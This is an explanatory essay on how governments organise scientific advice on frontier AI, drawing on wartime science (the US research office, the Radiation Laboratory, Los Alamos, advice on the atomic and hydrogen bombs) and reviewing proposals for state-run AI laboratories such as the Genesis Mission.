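# How governments organise scientific advice on frontier AI

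## What governments need from scientists, and why frontier AI makes it hard to get

Scientific advice to government is the knowledge and judgement that scientists give to officials, who then make the decision. Officials ask for it in emergencies such as epidemics and on long-term problems such as an ageing population. According to the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, its effect depends on how the audience perceives it as well as on how scientists express it. Most states use several channels at once. *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the EU*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), lists government agencies, permanent councils, temporary committees with one question to answer, in-house research centres and individual advisers.

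Scientific engagement covers every way that scientists take part in government work other than giving advice, including testing, building, negotiating and serving as officials. For example, a physicist who designs instruments to monitor a nuclear test ban, or who negotiates the ban with another country's delegation, usually works under different rules from a physicist on an advisory council that recommends the ban.

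Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them. A model that counts as frontier this year may not count next year, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out. In August 2026 that think tank put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. It also listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier developers. Governments worry that people will use these models to attack computer networks or make weapons, that the models will malfunction or escape human control, and that their wide use will destroy jobs on a large scale.

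### The jobs scientists do

Scientists' most familiar job in advising governments is to explain what a technology is, how it works and how far experts agree. Advisory councils, personal advisers to presidents and prime ministers, and independent study bodies do most of this. International scientific assessments, in which a panel of experts reviews published research without doing new research, do it for many governments at once. In October 2026 the White House gave a new task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

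Governments often ask the same bodies for forecasts, which are harder to provide. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes a centre that turns global climate models into local forecasts for Pacific islands, so that a water manager on Guam can prepare for an El Niño drought. Advisers on frontier AI have much less to work from than that centre, which has physical models and rainfall records. Developers cannot readily predict what a new model will be able to do, and some capabilities may stay unknown for a while after the model is built, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

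That is one reason why testing matters so much. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, often run before the model is released. Evaluations are the central work of the government AI safety institutes. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan soon did the same. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes these three as technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such bodies get their staff through direct hiring, fellowships and secondments, which are temporary postings in government for people who keep a job elsewhere.

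Scientists also build things for the state, most famously in wartime laboratories. State-run laboratories still do this work. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is already deploying AI agents across its national laboratories to speed up research.

The last job is lending authority to a decision, and officials are less open about wanting it. In the mid-1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote guidelines for estimating the cancer risk from chemicals. The White House budget office, which thought the agency was overstating the danger, stalled them. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) recounts how the agency overcame this opposition with help from a powerful congressional committee and from the EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists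 whose approval counted as evidence that the guidelines were sound. Expert panels with a formal role in regulation do this job most visibly. A shared scientific report can also do it at an international summit, when leaders cite it as grounds for what they sign.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Cash and colleagues studied water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries, and asked why decision makers used some scientific information and ignored the rest. Their answer has become the usual standard for judging scientific advice. Advice is credible if its users think it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant (the paper's term is "salience") if it bears on a choice the users face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair, unbiased and respectful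 of their concerns.

All of these are perceptions, so a ministry can accept a study that the farmers affected by it reject. Users who cannot check the science themselves judge its credibility by who took part and which organisation backs it.

More importantly, Cash and colleagues argue that advice which falls below a threshold on any one standard will probably have no effect, however well it does on the others. Improving advice on one standard can also weaken it on another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has distorted the science. Excluding officials reduces that suspicion, but the scientists may then answer a question nobody in government was asking. The paper offers no formula for balancing the standards.

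The US acid rain programme of the 1980s produced good science but lacked relevance to policy. Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980 to run for ten years. It had credibility because reviewers judged its science first rate, and a good claim to legitimacy because a statute required it and a task force from several agencies ran it. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) describes how it failed to give Congress the advice it was due. The programme owed Congress assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989 that would let politicians compare policies. A new director moved the effort from economic and policy analysis to natural science, and the programme disbanded the group that was to write the assessments. The first was two years late, the second and third never appeared, and the final report came too late to inform the debate on the Clean Air Act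 Amendments of 1990.

According to a summary of his views in *NAPAP*, Milton Russell, who chaired the oversight board, judged that the programme had produced an unprecedented body of research but had virtually no influence on the legislation. The case is complicated because the programme's fairness was by then also in dispute, after critics attacked the 1987 report for what its executive summary emphasised and left out. Pielke and Betsill add that some of the research later proved useful on other questions.

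Legitimacy can affect how accurate scientific advice is, as the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador suggests. Before the stock collapsed, government scientists estimated its size partly from the offshore fleet's catches. They had no comparable way to use inshore fishermen's reports that their own catches were falling. The inshore fishermen complained that the process was unfair, and it also left their evidence out of the estimate.

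### Advocates, brokers and the line between science and policy

An adviser who meets all of these standards still has to decide how far to steer the official's choice. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke distinguishes two roles that are easy to confuse. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen the range of options and leaves the choice to the official. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows the flights a customer could take without recommending one.

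Suppose a minister asks what to do about a new model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. An advocate might argue for delaying its release. A broker would set out the options and the likely consequences of each: delaying the release, giving network defenders early access, releasing the model with monitoring, or doing nothing.

Pielke regards open advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", an expert who presents a preference as though the science required it. He also thinks committees make better brokers than individuals, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. One objection is that nobody can be truly impartial. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves some constituency, and favours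 experts who admit their commitments and still try to help solve the common problem. The objection has some force for frontier AI, where many of the people who know most have worked for a developer, hope to, or have campaigned against one.

Exposing a stealth advocate requires knowing where the science stops and the preference starts, but in the cases Jasanoff studied, the parties were still bargaining over that boundary. In the 1970s the EPA had a set of principles for deciding which chemicals cause cancer. When the pesticide maker Velsicol asked the agency to send them to the National Academy of Sciences for review, the agency stressed that they were policy. But in the proceedings against two of Velsicol's pesticides, it asked the judge to accept the same principles as facts.

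Panels of outside scientists did not remove the ambiguity. In 1989 a new head of the EPA asked the Science Advisory Board to check a staff ranking of environmental problems. The board's committee of 45 experts, most of them scientists, concluded that subjective values always will, and should, influence such a ranking. The press still treated the committee's report as a victory for science. Jasanoff sums up the general finding in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*: the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy, which nobody fixes in advance.

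Someone has to choose where to set a legal threshold, and calling that choice technical makes it harder for outsiders to question. California, New York and Illinois, for example, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for this threshold, although it looks like a measurement of danger. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it, and the research group Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have done so by 2030. The European Union's threshold is a tenth as high, and developers can argue that their model is less capable than its training computation suggests.

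In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) argues that governments now want experts for their judgement under uncertainty at least as much as for their facts. Peer review was supposed to keep experts honest about facts, but it is a weaker check on judgement. Public scrutiny should therefore cover the advisory body itself, as well as the data and the individual members.

### Five questions about any arrangement

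That scrutiny consists of five questions: who appoints and pays the scientists, what evidence they may see, what they may publish, whether anyone must respond to them, and what happens when their advice is unwelcome.

Arrangements for scientific advice can change quickly without any change in the law. In November 2026, staff at the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Access to evidence also varies by country. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the EU's AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models that its counterparts elsewhere often lack.

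A legal duty to respond to scientific findings can matter more than the quality of the science. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare by affecting the ozone layer. The agency acknowledged in 1980 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, posed such a danger, but the Reagan administration was reluctant to act. An environmental group sued in 1984, relying on the wording of the 1977 law, and in the settlement the EPA agreed to do more research and support the international ozone convention. Nobody filed a similar suit over acid rain. Pielke and Betsill credit the legal duty, more than skilful research management, with bringing the United States back into the ozone negotiations.

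The acid rain programme also shows that a government can weaken unwelcome advice just by delaying it. A former head of the US ocean and atmosphere agency recalled that the programme's final report did not support every part of the first Bush administration's plans, and that officials showed no enthusiasm for publishing it on time.

### Why frontier AI is a hard case

The companies that governments want advice about control most of what an independent adviser would need. An acid rain researcher could take a sample from a lake without asking a power company, but nobody outside a developer can examine an unreleased model unless the developer allows it or a law compels it. Even then, access is often partial. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that a thorough evaluation may need more than the ability to send a model questions, such as a view of its internal workings or of the version that existed before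 its final tuning. Most of the computing power for training such models is in data centres that the companies own or rent. Many of the experts work for the companies too, and public institutes have to compete with the salaries they pay. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) warns that the labs are also drawing professors and students away from universities, and with them the expertise to govern what the labs build. An October 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, called on the US government to start rebuilding its own expertise at once. Working closely with the companies gets round some of these shortages, but critics of the first safety institutes told IAPS they fear that this closeness affects the institutes' impartiality. Governments can also use legal force, as the US Commerce Department did in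 June 2026 when it used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models, but officials with that power still need someone to tell them what a model can do.

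## Wartime laboratories: how scientists were mobilised in the Second World War

In 1940 the US government was short of expertise in weapons research because most of the people who understood the technology worked elsewhere. Governments are now short of expertise in frontier AI for much the same reason. The Army and Navy had small laboratories with weak links to the universities, and outside agriculture the federal government funded hardly any research beyond its own laboratories. By October 1941 a new agency had drawn 78 per cent of the country's top physicists into war research, nearly all of them still employed by universities and companies. These scientists had a great deal of say over how to build weapons but much less over how the government used them.

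### The research office and its contracts

The plan came from scientists. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation. He developed the plan with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Frank Jewett, the head of Bell Labs. In June 1940, as German armies crossed France, Bush took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt. The encyclopedia article *Office of Scientific Research and Development* recounts that the meeting lasted less than fifteen minutes and that Roosevelt wrote "OK—FDR" on the page. His approval created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Its members were the four men, another physicist, the commissioner of patents and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. Bush later admitted that creating the committee was "an end run" by a small group acting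 outside established channels.

The NDRC could pay for research but not for the engineering needed to turn a laboratory result into a weapon, and it depended on the president's discretionary money. In June 1941 Roosevelt therefore placed it inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. Congress funded the new office, which also took on military medicine and could build prototypes. Bush wanted the power to build prototypes so that he could make a working model of something the armed services had turned down and challenge them to ignore it.

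Bush reported directly to Roosevelt. In a foreword to Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), the official history of Bush's office, he called the office's independence from the military its essential element. He also wrote that Roosevelt left the office alone, while Churchill interfered in British research. Bush was hardly a neutral judge, and *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) warns that participants with their own policy agendas wrote much of the history. Gross and Sampat, both economists, still think that Bush's access to the president probably gave him more room to act than other directors would have had, though he used it sparingly.

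Ideas for NDRC projects came from its own scientists, the armed services or an allied government. A small group of specialists turned each idea into a proposal with a cost, a duration and a list of possible contractors. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, although he could approve an urgent request immediately. He thought most of the worthwhile programmes started at the lower levels, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. Military liaison officers followed the work from the first experiments to large-scale purchase, but the services replaced them so often that cooperation suffered. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals and committees of medical researchers gave each one a letter grade, an early form of the peer review that US health research still uses.

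Conant had expected the government to build laboratories and put the scientists in uniform, as it had in the First World War. Bush told him they would write contracts instead. To find contractors, the committee wrote to 725 colleges and universities about their staff and equipment. It favoured whoever could start soonest and do the work well. A contract named a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. It typically ran for about six months, and both sides understood that good progress would bring an extension. Most contractors began work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed.

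The office paid contractors on a principle of "no-profit, no-loss". *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) traces this principle to the need to attract contractors who had other things to do. The office reimbursed salaries and equipment directly. For overheads such as buildings and administrators, it paid universities an extra 50 per cent of salaries and firms an extra 100 per cent, the higher rate reflecting the tax that firms paid. Everyone knew these rates were rough, and James Killian, who ran MIT's administration, joked that leaving a university with neither profit nor loss was a "metaphysical concept". Audits at the end of the war found that 51 per cent of the large contractors had been overpaid, and the government recovered the excess.

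Under the first contracts issued by the US National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the government alone decided who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign. The NDRC then let most firms keep their patents in return for a free licence for military use, but the government kept ownership where public money had built the laboratory, as with radar. Roosevelt insisted that the government own all inventions from the atomic bomb project.

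The office also had to stop the Army from conscripting its scientists. Local draft boards decided who went to war, and they excused a man only if nobody else could do his job. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Draft and the Bomb (1942)*, describes the awkward letters that followed. In one, officials told a Missouri draft director that a man was a "cyclotron engineer" on one of the office's most important projects, but they could not explain what the project was. Some boards suspected that the young men were dodging service. In September 1942 a manager at the Chicago laboratory building the first nuclear reactor also argued that even junior assistants understood the purpose of the work, so the enemy might learn of it by capturing one of them at the front. The problem eased the next month, when the general in charge of the bomb project authorised what amounted to automatic deferments, although this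 required letting more officials know that a large secret project existed.

Keeping scientists in their old jobs created conflicts of interest. Bush took no government salary and stayed on the Carnegie payroll while Carnegie was eligible for contracts. The people best qualified to sit on the office's committees often worked for its contractors. The office applied the conflict rules loosely at first, then tightened them and lost some of its most knowledgeable members. John Burchard, one of its division chiefs, doubted that it could have functioned if the strict rules had applied from the beginning.

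### What the money bought

The office spent about $536 million, more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) counts 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors in the archives, fewer than the over 2,500 contracts reported in an earlier paper by Gross and Sampat. The contracts led to 7,910 reported inventions. Ten universities received 61.5 per cent of the research money, with 23 per cent going to MIT alone, while the ten largest industrial contractors got 12.5 per cent. Jewett told Bush that he had overheard scientists on a train calling MIT's share "immoral". Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected that big business and a few universities took most of the money, and that many contractors kept patents the public had paid for.

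Gross and Sampat (2023) tested whether this spending had lasting effects. For each US county and field of technology, they measured the share of patents in the 1940s that came from the office's research. Patenting in places with high and low shares had followed parallel trends before 1940 but diverged afterwards. Doubling the share was associated with about 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. Later government funding helped, but the growth did not depend on it. New firms started up and others moved in, including many that had taken no part in the war work.

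This method measures a widening gap between places, so some of the gain may come from inventors who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The country as a whole probably gained too, because after the war US patenting grew much faster than foreign patenting in the fields the office had funded.

Medicine received only 5 per cent of the budget. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), a summary of another study by the same two economists, reports that the 590 medical contracts had their largest lasting effect on subjects that few people had studied before the war. Publications in those subjects stayed higher for at least 25 years, while the wartime surge in already active subjects had faded by 1970. This is some evidence that a government can open up a neglected field by directing researchers to it, though these researchers were also motivated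 by the war and by having friends at the front.

### The Radiation Laboratory

The office's largest project began with technology shared by Britain. In September 1940 Henry Tizard, a chemist who had lost influence in London to Churchill's adviser Frederick Lindemann, led a mission to Washington that carried blueprints and prototypes of British inventions. In return the British wanted American secrets and the use of American industry. The most valuable item the mission brought was the cavity magnetron, a hand-sized device that produces powerful microwaves. Existing radar used longer waves and needed large aerials. With the magnetron, engineers could build sets that fitted inside an aircraft and showed much finer detail.

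The National Defense Research Committee set up a laboratory at MIT to develop microwave radar and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Work began on 10 November 1940, months before MIT had a final contract, with about 20 scientists under the physicist Lee DuBridge. By January they were testing a radar set on an MIT roof, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. When money from Congress ran late, MIT covered $500,000 of the payroll.

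Few companies had ever made such equipment, so the scientists could not hand a working model to a manufacturer and move on to the next one, as they had expected. Company engineers came to the laboratory to learn each device, and the laboratory's scientists followed it into the factory. Other staff went to bases and to the front, where they worked out tactics, trained operators and fixed faults. Gross and Sampat found that their presence also stopped soldiers from giving up on a new device after one bad trial, or from using it for jobs it could not do.

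The laboratory helped develop more than 100 radar systems. By July 1945 American industry had produced about $3 billion worth of radar, nearly half of it designed at the laboratory. One of the laboratory's sets aimed anti-aircraft guns automatically. In late August 1944, gun batteries using it stopped about 74 per cent of the German flying bombs they engaged. The batteries were also firing shells with a new radio fuse from another of the office's laboratories, so the result was not due to radar alone.

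Some people thought the laboratory had grown too big and proposed dividing its work among other universities. The NDRC refused because it thought this would slow the work and make it harder to coordinate and keep secret. The laboratory shut on 31 December 1945. A small part stayed at MIT as a peacetime electronics laboratory, and the staff wrote up much of what they had learned in 28 published volumes. Bush thought it helped that the whole arrangement was temporary, because people who do not depend on government for a career are freer to take risks.

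### Los Alamos

Bush's office also started the research that led to the atomic bomb. Its leaders disagreed about whether uranium had any military use, so they asked physicists who were not deeply involved in the field. The physicists recommended a much stronger effort but warned that results would probably take years. In October 1941 Bush took the matter to Roosevelt, who told him to go ahead and restricted decisions about the bomb to six people, including Bush and Conant.

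By the following spring there were five competing methods for producing the explosive material, and the office backed all five because nobody knew which would work. It spent about $19 million on the problem but could not afford to build factories, so on 1 May 1943 it handed its contracts to the Army's Manhattan Project. The Army spent roughly $2 billion. The Manhattan Project is the part of the wartime effort that supporters of state-run AI laboratories often cite.

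General Leslie Groves ran the project. That spring he opened a laboratory at Los Alamos, on an isolated plateau in New Mexico, to design the bomb. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed it. The University of California held the contract and employed the scientists. The Army controlled the site, fenced it, guarded it and censored the mail. Groves originally wanted the scientists to become officers, and Oppenheimer was willing. But Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists from the Radiation Laboratory, told Oppenheimer that good people would not come if they had to take military orders on scientific questions. Groves and Conant then agreed that the laboratory would stay civilian until the last and most dangerous experiments, but the scientists did not become officers even then.

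Groves also believed that each person should know only what the job required. The research office had similar rules between its divisions, which sometimes slowed its work. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks, largely over the security rules. But Oppenheimer won an important exception for scientists at the laboratory. Those with the right badge could attend a weekly meeting that could cover any part of the problem.

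This openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from the project's reactors would start to react too early in the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory was designing. Oppenheimer reorganised most of the laboratory within weeks around a harder design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. He could move people quickly because many of them already understood the whole problem. But the same broad access later allowed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, to give the Soviet Union a detailed description of that design.

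### The codebreakers' letter to Churchill

Scientists at Los Alamos who needed something could usually get it through Oppenheimer and Groves. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British centre that read German military messages, had no such route in the autumn of 1941. They were short of clerks, typists and machine operators, and because their work was secret, the departments that controlled staff did not know how important it was.

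On 21 October four of the senior codebreakers, Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry, wrote to Churchill without going through their superiors. They were careful to praise their commander and made small, specific requests. For example, one section had stopped its night shift for lack of staff, which delayed the reading of German naval messages by at least twelve hours a day. About twenty untrained clerks would be enough to restart the shift. Milner-Barry took the letter to Downing Street himself.

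The next day Churchill ordered "Action this day", with instructions to give them all they wanted and report back when it was done. Within a month the head of the secret service told him that every possible measure was under way.

This case does not show that governments can rely on such letters. Churchill read decoded messages every day and had visited Bletchley a few weeks earlier, so he needed no persuading that the work mattered. The request also needed few resources and did not question any policy. In 1945, scientists who made a more difficult request in the same way got a very different result.

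### Advice on using the bomb

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Bush, Conant and Karl Compton sat on it with senior officials and James Byrnes, who represented President Truman. Stimson added a Scientific Panel of four physicists who held senior posts in the Manhattan Project: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother.

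The panel joined the committee's meeting on 31 May. Over lunch, some of those present discussed whether a harmless demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender, but they objected that the bomb might fail or that the Japanese might bring prisoners of war to the site. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

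Many scientists at the Chicago laboratory, which had finished its main job, disagreed. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to the highest level before any use of the bomb. In June he chaired a committee of seven there, which argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed for an international agreement on atomic weapons. The committee proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

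Franck took the report to Washington on about 12 June but did not get to see Stimson. Arthur Compton left it with Stimson's office, with a covering note objecting that it did not account for the lives that using the bomb might save. Stimson probably never read the report.

Stimson's office asked the Scientific Panel to consider a demonstration. The four physicists reported on 16 June that their colleagues were divided, but that they themselves could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems, though the question they had just answered was mostly political and military. They had little evidence to go on, and Oppenheimer testified years later that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". An official could nevertheless tell the president that the scientists had considered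 a demonstration and rejected it. The panel's report lent authority to a recommendation that the committee had made two weeks earlier.

The committee stood by its recommendation on 21 June. It accepted part of another suggestion from the panel, that Washington tell its allies about the bomb before using it, and in July Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in vague terms. A few days after the June decision, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department wrote that Japan should get some warning. Like Franck, he failed to change the policy, even though he sat on the committee.

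Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped interest Roosevelt in uranium in 1939, tried to reach Truman directly. In May the White House sent him to Byrnes, who was unimpressed. In July he wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. He and 69 others at Chicago signed it. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos. Szilard agreed to send it through official channels, where it moved slowly until Groves passed it to Stimson's office on 1 August. The order to attack had gone out on 25 July. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw the petition. When Szilard asked to publish it after the war, the Army classified it.

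The petitioners did not speak for all scientists. That July, Arthur Compton arranged a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory. The most popular option, with 46 per cent, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Nobody defined the phrase, and a reader could take it to include an attack like the one on Hiroshima. Only 13 per cent wanted no military use of the weapon in the war.

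It is also unclear whether better access would have changed the outcome. The government had spent $2 billion on the assumption that it would use the bomb, and Truman inherited that assumption when he took office in April. Still, nobody had to answer Franck or Szilard. Their objections went through the army, which depended on their work, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to Congress or the public.

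### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

After the war Congress gave atomic scientists a formal way to advise the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a General Advisory Committee of nine members, whom the president appointed. Oppenheimer was its first chairman. Conant, Fermi, Rabi and DuBridge were also members, so veterans of the wartime laboratories dominated it. Members had access to secret information. The commission was required to have the committee but not to follow its advice.

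In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its nine advisers what they thought. Eight of them met at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash programme.

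Their report dealt first with technical questions. They thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that it would take material and people away from the production of ordinary atomic bombs, which they wanted to expand. They made the moral arguments in two statements. Six members, including Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, argued that the weapon might become an instrument of genocide and that the United States should never build it. Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the US government to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

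Critics complained that a scientific committee had no business giving moral advice. That is a fair complaint about the committee's remit, but the members had labelled their judgements as judgements. They openly acted as advocates, in Pielke's sense, at least to the officials who could read their secret report.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman referred the question to the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman. The military chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted the bomb, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence had been lobbying for it. On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. The public learned of the decision that day but could not read the advice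 against it, which stayed secret until the 1970s. When the physicist Hans Bethe criticised the programme in *Scientific American* that spring, the commission made the magazine destroy about 3,000 printed copies and cut several passages.

Later events partly supported both sides. Calculations in 1950 showed that the design under discussion in 1949 would not work, which confirmed the advisers' technical doubts. But Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design in 1951, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the five years. Soviet scientists had been working on their own hydrogen bomb since before the American decision. Nobody can now settle whether Stalin would have agreed to a ban.

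Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with access to secrets. In December 1953, after a former congressional aide said he was probably a Soviet agent, the commission suspended his clearance. Its chairman by then was Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had favoured the crash programme. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and a lie he had told security officers in 1943. The government had known about nearly all of this when it cleared him in 1947. A new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

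A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers, and the lawyers lacked the clearance to see some of the evidence. Bush testified that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commission upheld the result four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out. The majority cited his associations and defects in his character, and denied that his advice on the bomb had counted against him.

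The charges make that denial hard to accept in full, though his false statements would have troubled any security officer. Without a clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer see the evidence and officials could no longer consult him on it, so the government had no need to refute his views on nuclear weapons. He died in 1967, and in December 2022 the US Energy Department, which inherited the commission's work, annulled the decision on the grounds that the process had been flawed.

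## State-run AI laboratories, and how far the wartime comparison holds

When the Manhattan Project began, no company was building an atomic bomb, whereas companies already build and sell frontier AI and spend far more on it than governments do. Anyone who wants a state laboratory for AI therefore has to decide what the state would take over as well as what it would build.

### What people have proposed

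The best-known proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The leaders of Congress choose its twelve members, but Congress does not have to respond to the commission. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The commission asked for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a defence rating that would give the project first priority for supplies. Despite the name, this is closer to Vannevar Bush's wartime contracts than to Los Alamos.

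*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a more drastic version, in which the US government brings all AGI development under its direct control. The government might not need to nationalise any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president control who gets scarce materials and make companies accept defence contracts. If the government sent enough advanced chips to its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

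A project run by one country would alarm others. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with rival states would come last. Allies would join partly for access to AI chips. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate than one led by a company or a single state, and harder to misuse. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power. If developers found methods that needed much less, or learned to train across many small sites, control of the chips would matter less.

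Others would rather copy CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 and still pay for jointly. People use the phrase "CERN for AI" to describe different plans. The psychologist Gary Marcus used the comparison in 2017 to argue for a large public research effort on problems that companies were neglecting. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, who soon afterwards became the first chair of what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, imagined a sealed facility that would be the only legal place to build the most dangerous systems. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison in February 2025 for a €20 billion plan to build very large data centres with private partners.

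CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. The publication requirement would suit research into how models fail, but would be much less suitable for a frontier model, because anyone could copy the published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and remove the safeguards.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States has set up to a state-run AI laboratory is the Genesis Mission. President Trump ordered it on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it through its 17 national laboratories, some of which, including Los Alamos, began as part of that project. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by connecting its supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and AI models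 into one platform for researchers. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, gave narrower targets in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), including quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power in the 2030s.

Genesis uses frontier AI but does not oversee it. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, the budget request for the office in charge, uses "oversight" to mean managing the department's own programme, and nothing in it lets the office test or restrict a company's model. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* likewise presents Genesis as a way of using AI for science. The department also aims to build "frontier models for science and energy", according to another of its budget documents, but these will probably be specialised scientific tools rather than competitors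 to the companies' general-purpose models.

The mission's budget is hard to add up because much of it is money the department already had. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, counts $320 million in awards to develop the platform and about $294 million for research teams, most of it from regular appropriations. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) reports that the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments across over 15 agencies in July 2026. For the 2027 budget year, the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the new office, much of it for supercomputers. The office had received nothing in 2026.

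The same budget would cut the department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, by $1.1 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the Department of Energy. Gil denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But the White House's senior science adviser has acknowledged that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

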